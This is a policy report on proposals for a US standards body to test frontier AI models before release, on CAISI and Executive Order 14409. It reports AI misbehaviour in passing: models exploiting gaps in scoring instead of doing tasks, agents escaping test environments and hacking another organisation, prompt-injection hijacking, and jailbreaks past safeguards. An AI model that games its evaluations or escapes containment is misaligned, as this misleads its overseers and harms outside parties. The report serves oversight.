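# A Federally Overseen Standards Body for Frontier AI: Proposals, Precedents and Testing Before Release

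## What a federally overseen standards body is

A standards body is an organisation that writes the requirements products are tested against. Some standards bodies also run the tests, while others leave them to laboratories or auditors. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies proposed such a body for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In the best-known proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested a body that would examine each new frontier model before its release. The industry would pay for most of it, and the US government would oversee it. His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its members' fees that regulates US brokerage firms under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange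 Commission.

### Standards, evaluations, audits and licences

The word "testing" covers several activities that give outsiders very different amounts of power over a developer.

A standard is a written requirement. For an AI model, it might require every developer to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks with its safeguards switched off, and to hold the model back if it completes more than a stated share of the tasks. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer adds to stop misuse. AI model testing does not yet have settled safety protocols like those for work with viruses or radioactive material, according to Gold in *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report on the federal government's attempts at oversight.

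An evaluation measures what a model does under set conditions. Gray Swan, a testing startup, ran models from many developers through the same 25 scenarios to see how often each one exploited a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These rates are comparable because one tester produced them all, but a standard is needed to set how much cheating is too much.

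An audit checks a developer's claims and conduct as well as its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for work in which outsiders with deep access to confidential material verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against the relevant standards. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors come close to this definition, though OpenAI chose the assessors itself. One of them, the research organisation METR, will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and at monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

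Audits can find problems that a test of a finished model would miss. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another organisation's system, causing harm before any release. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

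A licence is permission that a developer must hold before releasing a model. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want a licensing regime for AI. The administration has nevertheless improvised something similar. The Commerce Department used an export control ban to force Anthropic to pull its Mythos and Fable models over worries about their safeguards, and the models returned only after the two sides resolved the matter. Under a proper licence, Anthropic would at least have known the conditions beforehand.

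### Four institutional forms

Most of the proposals fit one of four forms. They differ mainly in where the power to stop a release lies.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry body | The member companies, jointly | The members, the body or testers it invites | The members | Only the developer |
| Self-regulatory organisation under a federal agency | The body, subject to the agency | The body, with government laboratories on national security | Mostly the regulated companies | The body or the agency, once the law requires a pass |
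| Federal agency | The agency, within limits that Congress sets | The agency or testers it appoints | Mostly taxpayers, sometimes fees | The agency |
| Private verifiers recognised by law | Legislators, an agency or an accrediting body | The verifiers | Usually the developer | The government, if the law ties release to approval |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a voluntary industry body under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In late September it was still undecided whether SAFA would test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A member of such a body can release its model even if it dislikes a test result. Doing so may damage its reputation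 or its standing with the other members, but it breaks no law.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. In the US cases relevant here, a federal agency supervises the SRO. This arrangement is attractive because companies supply money and expertise while the government keeps final authority. Kahn thinks it also suits the administration's politics because the SRO operates at arm's length from government and doesn't rely on taxpayers for funding.

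Hassabis's body, however, would start with voluntary reviews, up to 30 days before release. During that phase only the developer could stop a release, as in a voluntary industry body, and the main difference would be the supervisor. The body could block a release only once passing its tests became a condition of deployment in the US. Hassabis ties that step to proof that the tests work and gives no date. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants a precise roadmap to mandatory ones, Kahn reports. His request is reasonable, because the body's main advantage over a voluntary industry body depends on a step that nobody has scheduled.

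Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Australia's government chose a similar form in November 2026. It plans a regulator that would enforce mandatory duties on frontier companies, including independent evaluation of their models, with "significant penalties" for breaches. The announcement included no draft legislation or thresholds, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). An agency with ample legal power can still lack people who can do the tests. The US government's tester, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a staff of roughly 30 and works through voluntary agreements.

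Under a system of private verifiers, the law recognises outside organisations that check developers, much as accountants check listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would hold verifiers to standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke their accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient verifier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

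Designers can also mix these forms. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the work by function. Neutral funders would pay for the specifications of what counts as safe, AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a public-interest record would run the evaluations. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued for an international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Any of the four national forms could operate under it.

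### The case for common tests

According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework by November 2025. Each framework is a company's own policy for testing and controlling its most capable models. The frameworks commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Many of the measures are voluntary, and the frameworks vary in scope and detail. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that much of the testing also stays in-house. Developers therefore set the thresholds, do much of the testing and decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold.

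The companies' risk thresholds are hard to compare. Most frameworks measure a new model against existing AI systems instead of against what people could do without AI, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). If every model grows more dangerous at about the same rate, each new one appears to add little danger. Thresholds also often don't specify whether the attacker is assumed to be a novice or an expert, which matters a great deal in hacking or biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a procedure for converting the companies' differing language into numerical minimums, with the evidence an auditor would need for each.

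Suppose developers A and B test their new models on the same 100 hacking tasks, and each has promised extra safeguards if its model solves 20 or more. Both report that their models solved 12, which is "below the threshold". But A allowed its model one attempt per task, while B allowed ten and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task within ten attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For A's model *p* is 0.12, which gives about 0.72, so under B's conditions it would solve about 72 tasks, far above the line. B's model solved 12 tasks with ten attempts at each, which implies a *p* of about 0.013, so under A's conditions it would solve one or two. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that fails a hard one once may well fail it ten times, so the true gap would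 be smaller, perhaps much smaller, and nobody could work out its size from the two announcements.

Other conditions can differ besides the number of attempts. A might have left its safeguards on while B switched them off. The length of the conversation can matter too. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

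Outsiders can seldom correct the comparison afterwards. Brundage and colleagues observe that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Nguyen and colleagues report that testers who want to see more need the company's permission, which is given for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

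A common test would make results comparable, but not necessarily correct. Nguyen and colleagues do not think the science of frontier assessment is settled. Models outgrow benchmarks, nobody reports the uncertainty in results, and a certificate for today's version may not hold for next month's. A flawed common test would also mislead everyone at once, whereas with separate tests, one developer might catch what another missed. That risk is a reason to keep revising a common test and to let developers run their own alongside it, but it is a weak argument for the present arrangement, in which a reader cannot tell which of two models did worse.

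### Why competition shortens testing

When a developer spends four more weeks on tests, it alone loses sales and falls behind its rivals. If the tests prevent a disaster, most of the benefit goes to other people. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public is exposed to the danger anyway and the delay achieves very little. Each developer can therefore have a reason to cut testing short, even when all of them would prefer that everyone tested for longer. A rule that also binds the rivals removes most of that reason, because no developer falls behind when all of them are delayed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the same coordination problem, in which a company's safety measures work less well if the others do not adopt comparable ones. Hassabis, who runs one of the competitors, writes that the field is locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical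 race and is failing to give itself the time it needs.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees. He thinks AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of September's events. His view has some support. OpenAI cancelled a release that month over safety concerns, although no licensing rule required it to, and California has since sued the company over its agents' behaviour, so carelessness does have legal consequences. But in the same month Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had broken out of test environments despite these incentives. A common prerelease test might not have prevented those failures either, since they happened during the developers' own testing. They are a stronger reason for audits than for a final test before release.

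Binding foreign rivals to the standards is also difficult. Kahn notes that a condition on US distribution would reach foreign developers who want American customers, but it would not affect a government that builds a model for its own military.

### Regulatory capture and open-weight models

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. A captured regulator may be too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. A captured regulator may also set rules so strict that only large firms can afford to comply. Axios points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, and that certification would be harder for startups. When Amodei asked for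 a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules could appear to be "moat digging". Government agencies can be captured too, particularly if their staff hope to work for the companies later.

The worry about shutting out competitors is greatest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a test before release is the last chance to intervene.

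Openness alone is a poor guide to how a model will score. In Gray Swan's tests, open models were generally easier to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The worst, from Nvidia, was hijacked 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. But the two worst models for exploiting gaps in the scoring were closed. Hassabis would apply the same process to open and closed frontier models and exempt all models below the frontier.

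### Main dates, June to December 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models before release. Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, and the FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. On 3 August the White House said that its voluntary testing framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Amodei called for slower development on 12 September. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and by 1 December Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act (Lau, Frame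 and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

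## Federal testing before release: CAISI and Executive Order 14409

The US government already tests many frontier models before release through CAISI's voluntary agreements. In the summer of 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second channel, a classified review of models' hacking ability in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the main say. Any new standards body would have to absorb these arrangements or work alongside them.

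### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, where CAISI remains. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not cover the other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the testing.

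The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and it still evaluates frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead on assessments related to national security.

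On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their existing agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements brought the number of participating developers to five, which did not include Meta.

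Congress has never established CAISI in statute, so its mission depends heavily on whoever runs the Commerce Department. Its leadership can also change abruptly. Shortly before the May agreements, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing The Washington Post, reports that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. Chris Fall replaced him. Because developers plan models years ahead, a tester that is so easy to redirect is a weak foundation for a lasting standard.

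### What CAISI tests

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version of a model refuses to write code that breaks into a server, evaluators can't tell whether it could have written the code. Without the refusals, they can measure the model's underlying ability, which is roughly what an attacker would have after defeating the safeguards. They can test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them.

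CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across government. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. This matters because a civilian laboratory may not know which steps of a weapons programme or a hacking operation are hard, and the people who do know often cannot discuss them outside those environments.

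By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased at the time. NIST gives this figure straight after a sentence about both predeployment and postdeployment work, so it covers both kinds, although news reports sometimes present it as a count of prerelease reviews. NIST did not break the total down by developer or risk, or report whether any evaluation had delayed or changed a release.

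CAISI has a staff of roughly 30, and the executive order gave it no money beyond existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmarks. Some help now comes from the companies. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with staff to work beside the evaluators. This help is useful and may be unavoidable, but it is awkward for a tester to give bad news to firms that lend it equipment and staff.

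### The text of Executive Order 14409

Much of the 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a process for prerelease review. They had to consult White House advisers and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. The order does not name CAISI.

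The agencies' first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because designation depends only on hacking ability, the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers. CAISI could still examine such a model, but only under its own agreements.

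The second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose together which partners receive the model early. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

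The 30 days thus run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and power companies on 31 March and to everyone else in May, government access would begin on 1 March at the earliest.

An unsigned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, defending the result as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation with security.

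Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to force two models off the market.

The order also sets no consequence for a bad test result. Reviewers who found a dangerous ability could warn the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to delay the release. The Congressional Research Service says there could be further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find problems. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive model details would attract attackers.

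### The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general users, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

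On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them produced the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get this ability from other models after the directive took Fable 5 off the market.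 But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government has given outsiders no comparable account to check against Anthropic's.

The legal basis looks weak. Commerce barred foreign nationals of every country, but the rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That seems a better fit, though Anthropic might still have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. The government also treated access to a model like the transfer of controlled technical knowledge, and it is debatable whether existing law supports that, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major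 Questions Remain*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Commerce eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to receive Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5's outage lasted 19. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) correctly gives 18 days for the controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Infosecurity Magazine)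 counts 19 days to 30 June, which is one too many.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspect ones. By Anthropic's figures, it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". An assessment in CAISI's own words would be stronger evidence, particularly since the old safeguards had prompted the order.

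The episode is a good argument for an agreed standard, because government testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic afterward. Anthropic notes that governments have no common measure of when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The government might have disputed that score, but both sides would at least have been using the same scale.

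### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told his staff that a limited release first was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported.

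The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. In its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. The restrictions were gone by 8 July. A White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no such permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

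Formally, OpenAI acted voluntarily, but it received the request while its closest rival's best models were offline under a government order, so refusing must have looked risky. OpenAI said that a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release models, and that companies and officials were having to act before the standards promised in the executive order were ready.

### The unpublished framework of August

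The agencies had until 1 August to finish. In early July officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models at home and abroad, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). When the White House declared the framework final on 3 August, an official said the agencies had met their deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

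Wang reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order's approach remained voluntary in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts it with a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would make NSA review compulsory.

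### The case for public triggers

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects that officials have left the decisions to their own discretion. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five practical questions about it.

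| Question | What the order provides | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | A classified threshold, applied by the NSA's director | Public categories of capability, clear enough for a developer to predict a review before training ends |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days of access, with no rule for extensions or for what follows | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power |
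| Who gets early access? | Partners whom the government and the developer choose together | Published criteria for eligibility |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No appeal, and no right that a court could enforce | Written reasons, a path out of any restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to publish anything | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

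The issue in the last row has become more pressing since the order. De Mooy notes that days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

De Mooy points out that US export controls have for decades combined public triggers with classified assessment. The rules stated an encryption key length or a level of computing performance, so a company could look up whether they applied to its product, while the government kept its methods for assessing the danger secret. The Fable directive was also an export control, but it was issued without any public trigger of this kind. De Mooy does not ask the government to publish its tests, so her argument avoids the obvious objection that a published test would tell attackers what to look for and developers what to train for. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*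 (Cooley, 2026) contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk tiers by published criteria.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, whereas developers often find out how well a model hacks only by testing it. The amount of computation used in training is easier to know in advance, and several laws and bills have based thresholds on it. A previous federal threshold was 10^26 operations, and the EU's is 10^25. But a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25, just below the US figure, and then make the model much better at hacking with a comparatively small round of further training. De Mooy therefore proposes using computation to determine which developers must come in for a review, with tests for dangerous capabilities to follow. A crude public threshold does little harm when used this way, because the harmless models it catches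 would undergo only a short review, and officials could revise it when dangerous models began to fall below it.

Her proposal on deadlines carries more risk, and it makes sense only if the agency has enough staff to meet them. If a developer may release its model whenever the government runs out of time, an agency with too few testers could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The government could still invoke another legal power, but it would need evidence, which an unfinished review might not supply.

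Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

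These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. That would partly answer Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wrote the November bill and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. The centres also do not depend on money from AI developers. An extra assessor would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable. The bigger limitation is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing who assesses its own agency's work. The centres would be well placed to catch technical errors, but perhaps less able to resist political pressure.

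A recent test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, shows that an official body can publish findings without revealing its methods. In spring 2026 its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours of testing each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The public report, released on 18 November, names the four products and describes the outcome but withholds the prompts and techniques, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between the products. It still disclosed more about its results than the White House has told outsiders about what its framework measures.

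## The Hassabis proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body

Two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Hassabis published the essay that brought the idea of a FINRA for AI to wide attention. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that the government's treatment of those models was "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted the new body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, but it did not exist by early December.

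Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay. In August 2026 he became the company's chair and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the change as a way to free Hassabis to shape how the world handles artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. He was still calling for international standards on 4 December, according to The National.

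The idea predates Hassabis's essay. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that in April he proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the structure in June under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In his essay, which is a personal one, Hassabis asks for considerably more than his company does in its paper.

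| | Google's paper, June | Hassabis's essay, July |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check first | Whether a company has followed its own safety framework, in a yearly audit | The model itself, before release |
| What a developer does before a release | Attests to the FARO that it followed its framework | Shares the model with the body up to 30 days ahead |
| The later stage | Audits of models against common standards, possibly compulsory | A pass as a condition of the US market |
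| Which models count | Initially those above 10^26 training operations, until a test of capability replaces that figure | Those that reach thresholds on the body's benchmarks |
| Supervising agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Unnamed |

*Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes Google's proposed audits as voluntary. Google would keep the audit reports confidential and let companies respond to the findings before the auditors finalised them. Hassabis doesn't say whether his proposed standards body would publish its results.

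### How the body would work

Hassabis suggests two possible legal forms for the body, a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. The industry would have to provide substantial funding, because the body would compete with AI companies for staff and need a lot of computing power for its tests. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, 100 engineers would cost about $100 million a year, not including the cost of running tests.

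The essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis went further in the Axios interview, describing a board with an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry and government. Thomas also wants an independent majority but sees no need for eminent scientists. Because the staff would design the tests while the board approved rules and settled disputes, he would look for judgement and experience of adversarial oversight. His view seems right, because the board's hardest task would be to stop a rich member company from selling its main product.

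A model would become "Frontier-class" by reaching set thresholds on benchmarks the body chooses, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI's progress. It is unclear whether the thresholds would rise with the best models. If they did, a dangerous model could fall out of the class without becoming any safer.

If a model had to solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks to qualify in 2027 and 80 in 2028, a startup's model that solves 70 would need a review in the first year but not the second, although it could do the same damage in both. A threshold tied to a fixed level of danger would avoid this, but it would cover more developers every year. Hassabis doesn't choose between the two, though his forecast makes the choice urgent. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's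 hacking abilities and more serious biological and nuclear ones.

The body would encourage frontier developers to publish model cards (documents with a model's technical details), maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which may motivate developers to comply at first. In the later phase, as he describes it, only passing the tests would become compulsory, so a developer with poor internal security could still qualify for the US market.

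The essay sets 30 days as the maximum for a review before release, although Kahn summarises it as a minimum. Testers would measure models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also test how models behave as agents carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and signs of deception. As a matter of good practice, they would also check whether the developer watermarks AI-generated images and whether the model produces text that lets people follow its reasoning.

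Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter at first, and replacing benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum. The developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would build its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would also work with the government to encourage outside auditors, who could help with assessments and write new tests.

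The body would test models for national security risks together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government research centres that include the nuclear weapons laboratories. This would give it expertise that few private testers have, but it would also create a secrecy problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI tester would soon produce such information, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies.

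They recommend deciding how to handle secrets before the first classified finding. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and only the government would hold the details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. Hassabis's plan needs an arrangement like this but does not include one.

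After release, developers would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. The essay does not say that the body could order a repair or a withdrawal, or whether an updated model would need a new review. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than a single version of a model. That would change Hassabis's design substantially, because under his proposal a model passes or fails a review at one point in time.

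The body's most far-reaching power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis covers this power in part of one sentence and doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide. The design's only sanction, exclusion from the US market, restricts release rather than development, so a developer could still train ever larger models and use them internally. The body would therefore depend on competitors agreeing to slow down together, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Thomas would have Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination.

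### From voluntary review to a required pass

Hassabis writes that testing could quickly become compulsory once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust". The essay does not say who would decide whether it had, and each obvious candidate has a conflict of interest or a limitation. The standards body would be judging its own protocol, and the developers would be deciding whether to make testing compulsory for themselves. A federal agency would be more neutral, but it might lack the expertise to disagree with either.

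The voluntary phase would also produce skewed evidence. A developer with a worrying model could keep it out of the review, so the body might mostly review models that their makers expected to do well. If no disaster followed those reviews, outsiders could not tell whether the tests had worked or the models had been harmless. A better trial would have one team secretly train a dangerous ability into a model to see whether the body's testers found it.

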